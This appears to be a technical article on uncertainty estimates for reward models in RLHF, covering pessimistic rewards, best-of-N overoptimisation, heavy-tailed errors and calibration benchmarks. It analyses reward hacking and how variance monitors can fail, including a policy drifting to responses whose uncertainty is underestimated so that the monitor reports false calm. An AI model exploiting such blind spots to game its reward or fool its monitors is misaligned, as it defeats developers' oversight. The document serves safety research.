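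For a single error bar, the closed-form formula of a sparse variational process is simpler than sampling and has no sampling noise. A faster alternative to direct sampling becomes worthwhile when monitoring requires the joint behaviour of many responses, because the computation for direct sampling grows with the cube of their number. In one simulation of a neuron, the faster method reduced the running time from 10 hours to 20 seconds.

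### Why a learned last layer has no residual

*Adaptive Resolution for Finite-Rank Gaussian Processes* is useful for seeing why none of this carries over directly to a Bayesian head on a reward model's embedding. As *Adaptive Resolution for Finite-Rank Gaussian Processes* (2025) points out, the number of terms in a finite basis determines the support of the prior, meaning the set of functions that the prior allows at all. When the basis approximates a fuller process, a developer can compare the two and measure what is missing. The last layer's linear kernel, zᵀz'/λ, doesn't approximate anything fuller, so

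k(x,x) − φ(x)ᵀΛφ(x) = zᵀz/λ − zᵀz/λ = 0

at every input. The formula finds nothing missing, even if the true reward depends on something that no linear function of the embedding can express.

A developer can choose a fuller kernel, but the residual then depends on that choice. Adding a squared-exponential kernel on the embedding, with variance a, would raise the predictive variance far from the data by a, so a monitor with a set to 0.01 would differ greatly from one with a set to 1. The developer can fit a to the comparisons, but the fitted value reflects only how far rewards depart from linearity among responses that people have judged.

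The reward network itself offers a less arbitrary candidate. Approximate the reward as a linear function of all the network's weights near their trained values. The derivative with respect to the head's weights is the embedding z, and the derivative with respect to the hidden weights is another, much longer vector g. If the hidden weights have prior variance 1/λ_h, the kernel becomes

zᵀz'/λ + gᵀg'/λ_h.

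The last-layer kernel is now a truncation of a larger kernel, with residual ‖g‖²/λ_h. Computing g takes a backward pass, which needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so this residual requires far more computation than the others. It also overstates the uncertainty, because the comparisons provide information about the hidden weights too.

Taking that information into account would require a matrix with billions of rows, or a way to avoid building it. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, uses stochastic gradient descent to draw posterior samples for such linearised networks, and applies the method to an image classifier with 25 million weights and 1.2 million training images. A 7-billion-parameter reward model has 280 times as many weights. λ_h would still need a value, and that value scales the prior variance that the hidden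 weights contribute on an unfamiliar response.

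## What understated uncertainty does when a policy selects for high reward

An error bar that is too narrow does little harm on a randomly chosen response. But training favours responses with high scores, and a score can be high because the response is good or because the reward model overrates it.

### Unusual inputs, large errors and top scores

A response can be in the "tail" in three senses. It can be an unusual input, far from anything annotators have compared; its score can have an unusually large error, even if the response looks ordinary; or its score can be among the highest of the candidates. Optimisation acts directly only on the top scores, while a Gaussian process's error bar measures only how unusual the input is. The error bar is therefore useful if unusual inputs have large errors and those errors push responses to the top. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating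 Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes the first condition, that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward error.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show how far into the top scores best-of-N selection reaches. Rank all possible responses to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward at quantile u. The selected response then has an expected true reward of

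V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du, integrating from 0 to 1.

About half of the weight in this integral lies in the top 1% of scores at N = 64, and half lies in the top 0.07% at N = 1,000. A reward model can be badly wrong in a region this small and still do well on average.

### The pessimistic reward

A developer can also use the error bar to lower the reward of uncertain responses. Hahami and colleagues derive how large the reduction should be. Let p be the distribution of a response's reward given the data, with mean μ and variance σ². An imagined adversary may replace p with any other distribution q, at a price of β·KL(q‖p). The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for

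E_q[r] + β·KL(q‖p).

The adversary's best choice is q(r) ∝ p(r) exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting it gives

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is Gaussian, the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the pessimistic reward is

μ − σ²/(2β).

The general formula includes three rules that developers already use to combine the scores of several reward models. The result approaches the average score as β grows, because the adversary can change less, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. For values in between, the Gaussian version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The third rule does the same, except that developers tune the multiple instead of fixing it at 1/(2β). This β need not equal the weight of the KL penalty in training, though Hahami and colleagues use the same value for simplicity.

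The case for pessimism, which subtracts an uncertainty term from the reward, is that optimisation finds overrated responses more often than underrated ones. The mathematics alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues also derive an effective reward from Bayesian inference without an adversary, and that derivation adds the term, giving μ + σ²/(2β).

At β = 0.05, each 0.1 of variance lowers the reward by 1.0. If truncation or variance starvation understates a response's variance by 0.1, its reward is 1.0 too high. The best policy weights responses by exp(reward/β), so this response gets e²⁰, or about 500 million, times the weight it should have.

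If the same 0.1 is missing for every response to the prompt, however, the excess is a shared offset and cancels out. Understating variance does harm when the variance is understated more for strange responses than for ordinary ones, which is the usual result of variance starvation.

In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study this exponential weighting in a simplified model where the reward depends on one hidden direction of a Gaussian input. They point out that a small average error on the starting policy's responses doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because the weighting can amplify mild errors where rewards are high. Lowering β increases both the possible gain and the effect of these errors, so only a limited range of β is acceptable.

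The Gaussian formula can also subtract too much. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.71, so at β = 0.05 the formula gives −6.5, far below the lowest score, while the exact expression gives −0.92. The variance estimate is also unreliable with small ensembles. For five models, its relative standard error is about 71%.

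### Selecting the best of a thousand

Suppose the true rewards of the candidates follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score adds an independent Gaussian error with variance 0.25. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 1,000 standard Gaussian draws averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.62. On average, error accounts for 0.25/1.25 = 20% of that score, so the selected response has a true reward of about 2.90 and a score that is about 0.72 too high. A monitor with a reported error variance of 0.06 would predict an excess of only 0.19.

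| Candidates | True reward of the winner | Actual excess in its score | Excess predicted from a variance of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The true reward keeps rising in this example, so the understated variance makes the developer too optimistic but doesn't lead to a worse choice. Multiplying every score by 0.8 would remove the average excess without changing the winner. A correctly specified Gaussian process already does this, because its posterior mean shrinks noisy evidence towards the prior mean. A process with an assumed error variance of 0.06 would multiply by 0.94 instead, leaving an excess of 0.52.

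Unequal error variances change which response wins. Suppose 2% of the candidates are unusual responses with an error variance of 1.0, and the rest have an error variance of 0.05. True rewards have the same distribution in both groups. In best-of-1,000 selection, an unusual response then wins about 20% of the time, and its score is too high by about 1.8 on average when it wins. The pessimistic reward at β = 0.05 would prevent this, since it subtracts 10 from the score of each unusual response and 0.5 from the others. But if variance starvation lowers the reported variance of the unusual responses to 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 for every response, and the unusual ones still win about 20% of the time.

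Gui and colleagues prove that selection can become worse than choosing at random. If the errors are Gaussian but their variance depends on the true reward, the true reward of the winner approaches, as N grows, the level where the error variance is largest. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, selection ends up choosing those. In one simulation with true rewards between −1.73 and 1.73, the winner's true reward fell 1.94 from its peak by N = 512. This can happen even when the scores rank most pairs correctly, as they did for 83% of pairs in one of the failing simulations.

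Such failures seem rare at moderate N. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than average, and all six involved the same code-generation task.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Gaussian errors rarely take extreme values. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can achieve when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that e^(cx)·P(error > x) goes to infinity for every c > 0. They prove that if the starting policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any reward level and any positive KL bound, there is a policy whose average proxy reward is above that level and whose KL divergence from the starting policy is below that bound.

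The proof raises the total probability of all rewards above a high level a to c/a. This adds about c or more to the average reward, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

(c/a) · log[(c/a) / P(reward > a)].

If P(reward > a) = a⁻³ under the old policy, then moving 1% of the probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the old policy of 0.15 nats. The same gain from rewards above 1,000,000 requires only 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a standard Gaussian, moving 1% of the probability above 1,000 would require about 5,000 nats. If the extreme rewards are due to error, the true reward hardly changes, because the new policy differs from the old one on very few responses.

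This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward. It extends to language models because each new token is simply added to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for light-tailed errors: as β goes to zero, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit. The result requires that the true reward be unbounded and that the errors be independent of it, and they say independence seems not to hold in practice. In their counterexample, the true reward is a standard Gaussian. The error has variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. No error is biased or heavy-tailed, but nearly all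 of the highest scores go to mediocre responses with large errors. They state that the expected true reward approaches 0 as the required score rises. The limit should be 1, because responses near the top of the mediocre range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but in either case the true reward stops improving.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in their experiments. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave roughly Gaussian scores to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best sequence found for 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so heavy tails remain possible. They conjecture that the over-optimisation observed by Gao and colleagues instead comes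 from dependence between the error and the true reward. This fits the examples with unequal variances.

Gui and colleagues give the corresponding results for best-of-N when errors are independent and true rewards are bounded. As N grows, the winner's true reward rises towards the maximum if the errors are Gaussian. It levels off if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average of a random choice if they follow a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails. In simulations using Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward had visibly fallen by N = 512. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising, although in theory it must fall later.

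One remedy is to replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalises large increases in a response's probability more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that the best policy then multiplies each response's original probability by a power of its reward above a threshold, rather than by an exponential. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, fixing this divergence limits how much the proxy reward can rise. This prevents runaway scores but doesn't guarantee good responses. Common reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so to test the method they had to create heavy tails by raising rewards to powers as high as ten.

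### Why more basis functions don't change the tail

With Gaussian weights, a weighted sum of any number of basis functions has a Gaussian distribution at every input, as does the exact process. Adding functions can restore missing variance, but it can't make extreme errors more probable for a given variance. Under a Gaussian, the probability of an error more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. Under a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about one in 620.

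The pessimistic reward depends strongly on the shape of the distribution. With variance 0.1 and β = 0.05, the pessimistic reward for a Gaussian is 1.0 below the mean. For a Laplace distribution with the same variance, E[exp(−r/β)] is infinite, so the pessimistic reward is minus infinity. At this β, the Laplace expectation is finite only if the variance is below 0.005.

Student-t processes seem like a natural alternative, because they keep the kernel but have heavier tails. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that for a fixed kernel the posterior mean stays the same, while the posterior covariance is the Gaussian one multiplied by

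(ν + q − 2) / (ν + n − 2), with q = tᵀK⁻¹t.

ν sets how heavy the tails are, t contains the n observed values, and K is their prior covariance, including noise. If the values vary more than the kernel predicts, q exceeds n and all the error bars widen. The observed values therefore affect the variance, unlike in a Gaussian process. *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018) adds that when the values vary about as much as expected, the two processes have roughly the same covariance.

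This wouldn't help a reward monitor much. The posterior has ν + n degrees of freedom, so with 62,000 measurements its tails are nearly Gaussian. The factor is also the same for every response, so it can't correct a variance that is too small only on unusual responses. And the formula assumes measured values, so comparisons would still need an approximation.

For heavy-tailed rewards, Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile methods, such as averaging the worst 5% of a response's possible rewards. For a Gaussian, this average is μ − 2.06σ. The average is also finite for many distributions where the exponential formula is not. But quantiles computed from a posterior that understates variance are too close to the mean, and quantiles that a network learns from labels are extrapolations wherever labels are missing.

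Chowdhury and Gopalan address a different problem, heavy-tailed measurement noise. They show that ordinary Gaussian-process confidence intervals are unlikely to be correct under such noise, and they cut off extreme contributions separately in each direction of a finite basis. Preference labels are binary, so they have no extreme values to cut off. Extreme reward errors arise when the model extrapolates from those labels.

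### Blind spots of the embedding

A Gaussian process treats responses with the same embedding as identical and barely distinguishes those with nearly identical embeddings. For example, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, a flawed response 0.1 length-scales from a measured one has a posterior variance of 0.10, compared with 0.09 at the measured response.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, demonstrated this problem, called feature collapse, on images. They trained networks with a Gaussian-process output layer on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals, and tested whether the uncertainty could distinguish these photographs from images of house numbers. One such method had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.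 With a network that approximately preserved distances between inputs, the AUROC was 0.959. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

In that method, the training objective encouraged collapse because it included a penalty that shrinks as the embeddings of training inputs move closer together. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such penalty, but its training objective also doesn't encourage it to preserve distinctions that never helped to predict a preference, such as the one between a correct proof and a subtly broken one that annotators couldn't tell apart. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as a challenge for methods that estimate uncertainty in a single forward pass.

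A policy can also exploit a feature that is common in the data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports a case where about 8% of the training responses contained lists, but about half of the policy's responses did after reinforcement learning. Every reward model in the ensemble favoured lists. In a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, 8% would be about 10,000 responses, so an exact Gaussian process might have narrow error bars on lists even if annotators liked them only in certain contexts.

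Penalising the reported variance can also lead the policy to responses whose variance is underestimated. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that optimising against a learned model leads a policy to inputs the model gets wrong, and a variance estimate is a learned model too. Suppose a prompt has many possible responses with equal scores and a correct variance of 0.2, but the reported variance is 0.2 for 90% of them and 0.05 for the rest. At β = 0.05 the penalties are 2.0 and 0.5. This difference multiplies the relative weight of the underestimated responses by e³⁰, or about 10¹³, so nearly all of the policy's probability moves to them. The average reported variance falls from 0.185 to 0.05, so the monitor shows declining uncertainty while the correct value remains 0.2. A developer who penalises variance should therefore monitor training with a separate estimate, preferably one based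 on a different embedding.

### Choosing a monitoring statistic

If every response in a batch has variance 0.05 and 2% of them rise to 1.0, the batch mean rises only to 0.069, but the 99th percentile rises to 1.0.

A percentile has to suit the batch size and the rarity of the problem. In a batch of 100 responses, the 99th percentile is roughly the second-highest value, and the batch has a 40% chance of containing fewer than two of the unusual responses. If the unusual responses make up only 0.5% of the policy's output, the 99th percentile will usually stay at 0.05 even in a large batch. Counting the responses above a fixed threshold works better because the counts can be added over many batches.

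The monitor should also give more weight to responses that training reinforces. Suppose there are 1,024 responses in groups of eight, and 20 of the responses are unusual, each in a different group. If each unusual response has the highest reward in its group, the average variance among the 128 group winners is about 0.20, four times the ordinary value. The developer should first check the winners whose advantage is most likely to have the wrong sign.

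Relative thresholds make a monitor less sensitive to variance starvation. A penalty requires the correct variance, but an alarm only requires strange responses to have higher variance than ordinary ones. If more data shrink all the variances by a factor of ten, a threshold computed from the starting policy's responses shrinks with them. But when the data cover every direction about equally, strange and ordinary responses have nearly the same variance, and no threshold can separate them. With plain Nyström features, strange responses can even have the lowest variance, so a developer should also check for unusually small values.

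Mahalanobis distance is a similar statistic that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. For an embedding z, it is the square root of

(z − z̄)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − z̄),

where z̄ and C are the mean and covariance of the starting policy's embeddings. It takes about as much computation as the Bayesian head's variance, but it measures distance from the policy's earlier responses rather than from the labelled comparisons. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses exploiting the reward model consistently had much larger distances than normal ones. That result comes from a reward model with a specially compressed embedding and may not apply to an ordinary one.

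A developer might also use only the distribution of scores, which requires no error bar. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the shape of the distribution's upper end for each prompt and selects more cautiously when many responses score near the maximum. It reports better results than a fixed selection rule on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tasks. But the shape of the distribution doesn't show which high scores are wrong. Gui and colleagues didn't test this method, but they tested a simpler measure of the spread among top scores as a predictor of where limiting N would help. Its AUROC was 0.355, worse than chance. A measure that used correctness labels for the top responses reached 0.983, about the same as ordinary ranking accuracy at 0.972.

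### Thresholds, false alarms and quiet monitors

A threshold at the 99th percentile of the variances for the starting policy's responses flags 1% of responses even if the policy never changes. With 1,024 responses per training step, that is about ten per step and 10,000 over 1,000 steps, more than most developers could check by hand.

A more practical rule sets the threshold at the 99.9th percentile and raises an alarm only when several responses exceed it. In a step with 1,024 responses, about one exceeds it by chance. If the responses are independent, requiring five gives about four false alarms in 1,000 steps, and requiring seven gives about one in 10,000. A shift that made 2% of responses highly unusual would put about 20 above the threshold, so either rule would detect it easily. However, responses to the same prompt are not independent, and one strange prompt could trigger an alarm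 on its own. Counting prompts instead of responses avoids this. The developer also needs a large baseline sample, since even 100,000 responses put only 100 above the threshold.

Real improvement will trigger some alarms, because a policy that learns to write better answers also moves away from its old ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect labels, or consult a stronger judge as Xu and colleagues did, before deciding whether to stop training.

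The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. The monitor may raise no alarm even if annotators share a bias, the embedding hides a flaw, or the policy has moved towards responses whose variance is underestimated. It may also miss a rare flaw. If none of 1,024 independent responses has a particular flaw, the flaw's true frequency could still be as high as 0.29% at 95% confidence. At that frequency, a set of 1,000 candidates contains at least one flawed response about 95% of the time, and best-of-N will choose it if its score is high enough. Gui and colleagues likewise say of their own tests that a finite set of responses can't show that selection is safe for a larger N.

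The most direct check is to label a random sample of the responses with high scores and low reported variance, since an alarm based on variance never flags them. Gui and colleagues used labels on top-scoring responses to decide where to limit N in best-of-N sampling. In the six code-generation cases where the top-scoring responses were worse than average, the limit raised the share of correct answers on held-out data by about nine percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32.

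## Calibration tests on held-out preference data

A developer can check a reward model's error bars without training a policy by testing the model on held-out labelled comparisons. These tests can measure whether annotators choose a response 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%, and whether the error bars are wider on the comparisons that the model gets wrong. Reward models have mostly done well on the first test, but the evidence is weaker on the second, which a training monitor depends on.

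### Two kinds of calibration error

The usual measure of the first property is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts comparisons into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |f(B) − p(B)|.

Here n is the number of test comparisons, |B| is the number in bin B, p(B) is the average predicted probability that annotators choose the first response, and f(B) is the fraction of comparisons in the bin where they did. If the model predicts 80% for a bin of 1,000 comparisons and annotators choose the first response in 700, the gap in that bin is 0.1.

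*RewardUQ* adds a measure for error bars, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE). Each reward interval extends a fixed multiple of the standard deviation above and below the score, and the intervals of two responses give a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability. The EBCE sorts comparisons by lower bound and counts only violations:

EBCE = Σ (|B|/n) · max(l(B) − f(B), 0),

where l(B) is the average lower bound in the bin. The upper bounds need no separate formula, because *RewardUQ* enters every comparison in both orders, and an upper bound in one order is a lower bound in the other. Leaving out the reversed copies loses information. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of control tasks, the preferred item always comes second, so its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

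### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* tested four ways of producing an error bar:

| Method | Where the error bar comes from | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | Gaussian posterior over the weights of one linear head | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of heads | disagreement among 20 small networks on one shared embedding | 32 billion |
| Ensemble of adapters | disagreement among 8 sets of small changes to the whole network | 4 billion |
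| Dropout | disagreement among 20 passes that each switch off random parts of the embedding | 4 billion |

The dropout method fine-tunes a language model on the comparisons, without a reward head. A response's reward is the log of the ratio of its probability after fine-tuning to its probability before.

The generic backbones were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork backbones were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned as reward models. *RewardUQ* tuned every method on UltraFeedback, using about 62,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. It tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, then repeated the training on two more datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs.

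To rank the methods, it counts a prediction as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let W be the fraction of correct predictions, C_T the fraction that are confident and correct, and C_F the fraction that are confident and wrong. The ranking score is

C_T / (W + 0.2(1 − W)) − C_F / ((1 − W) + 0.2W).

Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons, with 50% of its predictions confident and correct and 5% confident and wrong. It scores 0.46. Removing its error bars makes every prediction confident, which lowers the score only to 0.40. A model with 90% accuracy and no error bars scores 0.62, so a high ranking on this score may mostly reflect accuracy.

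The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better with UltraFeedback as the training data, so *RewardUQ* doesn't recommend a single method. Both methods that freeze the backbone did much better with Skywork models than with generic Qwen3 models, where they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which retrain the network. A Bayesian head can only use distinctions that the embedding already contains, so it makes sense to build a monitor on a finished reward model rather than a general language model.

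For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all models and datasets, the EBCE was typically below 0.04, but it spiked sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gains in the ranking score diminished with larger backbones, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Smaller models mostly gave predictions near 50%, but were slightly overconfident when they were more certain.

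### Why a low bound error is weak evidence

A model that reports bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison has an EBCE of zero, although its error bars are useless. A model with no error bars can also have a low EBCE. If both bounds equal the prediction, the EBCE is half the ECE, because the EBCE counts only overestimates and the reversed copies turn every underestimate into an equal overestimate. Such a model has an EBCE of 0.01 if its ECE is 0.02, and 0.05 if its ECE is 0.1. An EBCE of 0.05 is not much worse than the 0.04 that *RewardUQ* gives as typical.

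The low values are also partly a result of selection. Before ranking each method's settings, *RewardUQ* discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on the validation pairs.

Averaging within bins hides rare failures. Suppose a bin of 1,000 comparisons has an average lower bound of 0.70, and annotators choose the first response in 83% of the 950 ordinary comparisons but in only 20% of the 50 strange ones. The overall frequency is 80%, which is above the bound, so the bin adds nothing to the EBCE. Yet the bound is 0.5 too high for the strange comparisons, which a monitor needs to find.

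The Bayesian head's results show that the EBCE reveals little about the width of an interval. As explained earlier, *RewardUQ* leaves the weights p(1 − p) out of the matrix H. Where comparisons outweigh the prior, this makes the variance at least four times too small and the standard deviation at most half of what it should be. The head's reward interval also extends only half a standard deviation each way, compared with two for the ensemble of heads and dropout. The interval therefore covers at most a quarter of the correct standard deviation each way, and a Gaussian falls within such a range only about 20% of the time.

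The printed formulas contain a second discrepancy, with the opposite effect. The training loss averages over comparisons before adding the penalty λ, while H sums over comparisons and adds the same λ. To match the loss, H would need a prior term of nλ, where n is now the number of training comparisons. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, this is 620 instead of 0.01. If the code follows the formulas, a weight that no comparison affects has a variance of 100, whereas the prior used in training implies 0.0016. The error bars would then be too narrow in familiar directions and very wide in unfamiliar ones. This might help a monitor separate strange responses from ordinary ones, but the intervals wouldn't correspond to meaningful probabilities.

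*RewardUQ* also runs no reinforcement learning, so none of the test responses were optimised against the reward models. A fixed benchmark contains few of the responses that a policy learns to produce when it is trained for high scores.

### Whether the error bar finds mistakes

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether a reward model's error bars are wider where the model is wrong. They trained ensembles on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pre-trained language model with a new random final layer, and they fine-tuned all of its layers on its own random half of the data.

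The averaged predictions were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training. But the disagreement between members did little to help choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the most uncertain one for labeling. After 4,096 labels, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

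This could have happened even with good error bars, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore built a test with known answers. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured how far each prediction was from the true probability. The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so even the larger ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in the ranked errors.

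A model's probabilities can be accurate overall and still give little indication of where it is wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pre-trained model. They tested only summarisation, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the correlation between uncertainty and error might be higher on other tasks or with larger models.

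Later work is somewhat encouraging. Cercola and colleagues report that error bars from a Bayesian last layer helped them choose comparisons when fine-tuning a 70-million-parameter language model, although their selection rule also favoured responses with high predicted rewards. Xu and colleagues used an approximate Gaussian process to send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, which improved accuracy far more than sending random pairs. *RewardUQ* shows how much a backbone trained on preferences can improve a simple head.

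These results don't replace the test with known answers, because we can't tell from real labels how far a predicted 70% is from the true probability. A Bayesian head also only partly avoids the suspected cause of the weak correlation. It computes variance from a formula, so it doesn't need a varied ensemble, but it relies on a single backbone and treats that backbone's embedding as certain. Repeating the 2022 test with a Bayesian head would take fairly little compute, since the developer could reuse stored embeddings.

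### Models that predict a variance

Some reward models output two numbers for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. They treat an annotator's impression of the response as a random draw from a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation, so the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

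*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons alone don't determine the means and standard deviations of the rewards. Adding a constant to all the means changes no predicted probability, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.5 give the same prediction as means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 5. Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ between prompts. Comparisons therefore can't show whether the rewards for one prompt are more uncertain than those for another, which matters for a monitor that pools responses from many prompts.

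Measuring how much the reward distributions of two responses overlap can avoid the scaling problem. A common measure is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is exp(−(r₁ − r₂)²/(8s²)) when both distributions have standard deviation s. It doesn't change when the rewards and s are multiplied by the same number. But a large overlap can mean either that the two responses are about equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart.

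The anchor method instead adds labels for single responses. Each label records whether a response's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂. If the model assigns probabilities q₁ and q₂ to these events, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on a standard Gaussian (z = Φ⁻¹(q)), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If a response exceeds thresholds of −1 and 1 with probabilities of 84% and 16%, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

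On HelpSteer3 with a 3-billion-parameter backbone, the best anchored model got 83.8% of RewardBench comparisons right, compared with 78.7% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 79.4% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. However, the anchor labels came from a separate reward model or a strong language model acting as a judge, and the baselines didn't have them, so some of the gain may come from the extra supervision and not from a better variance. The labels also don't quite match the theorem, which assumes that a response exceeds each threshold with some probability. In practice, the judge gives each response one score, which either exceeds the threshold or doesn't. The fitted standard deviation may therefore partly measure how hard it is to predict the judge's score from the embedding.

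Even when a network's predicted variance is correctly identified, it measures annotator noise, whereas a Gaussian process's variance measures a lack of data. Far from the data, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel returns to its prior variance, but the network extrapolates and may output any positive number. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses predicted distributions to measure variation in human preferences, and disagreement among several such models to measure lack of knowledge.

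The training labels also affect calibration. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual Bradley-Terry loss gives preferences of 51% and 99% the same label. They suggest training on preference strength with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. The anchor paper's baselines allow a partial check, because one Bradley-Terry model was trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response and another on the majority vote alone. With the MultiPref dataset and a 3-billion-parameter backbone, the first model had a Brier score of 0.236 on the PPE-P benchmark and the second had 0.295. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. The advantage didn't hold on RewardBench, where the majority-vote model did slightly better, at 0.194 against 0.209.

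### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals until they contain the right answer often enough on held-out data. Pan and colleagues apply it to a reward model that divides the range of possible rewards into slices with equal predicted probability. For each held-out response, they try the narrowest single slice, then the narrowest run of two adjacent slices, and so on, and record how many slices it takes to contain the annotators' rating. With 999 held-out responses and a 90% target, they take the 900th smallest count. The interval for a new response is the narrowest run of that many adjacent slices.

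If the new response comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds even if the reward model is poor, although the intervals will then be wide. But the method needs numerical ratings, which ordinary preference data don't include.

Pan and colleagues tested the intervals on three datasets of rated responses. On the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty, the model explained slightly more of the variance in ratings than the best earlier method did: 0.543 against 0.527 for HelpSteer, 0.794 against 0.770 for UltraFeedback, and 0.985 against 0.955 for PKU-SafeRLHF. This shows that the widths rank responses usefully, but the result would be the same if every interval were a hundred times narrower. Pan and colleagues don't report how often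 the intervals contained the true rating. The abstract says that the method reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but the experiments cover only offline reward prediction, and the conclusion leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

Their proposal for training also has a weakness. It reduces the advantage of uncertain responses but still compares every score with the ordinary group average. In their example of four responses, the padded answer had an advantage of +1.66 and the good answer −0.15. If the padded answer's score has a noise variance of 150 and the other scores have none, their formula reduces the padded answer's advantage to about +0.18. But it also lowers the good answer's to about −0.40, because the group average is still 9 and the formula divides by a smaller standard deviation. An average that gave less weight to uncertain scores would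 avoid this.

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the training data instead. It estimates how reliable each answer in a comparison is and gives more weight to comparisons between reliable answers. This may improve the reward model, but it doesn't provide an error bar for new responses.

### Coverage after the policy changes

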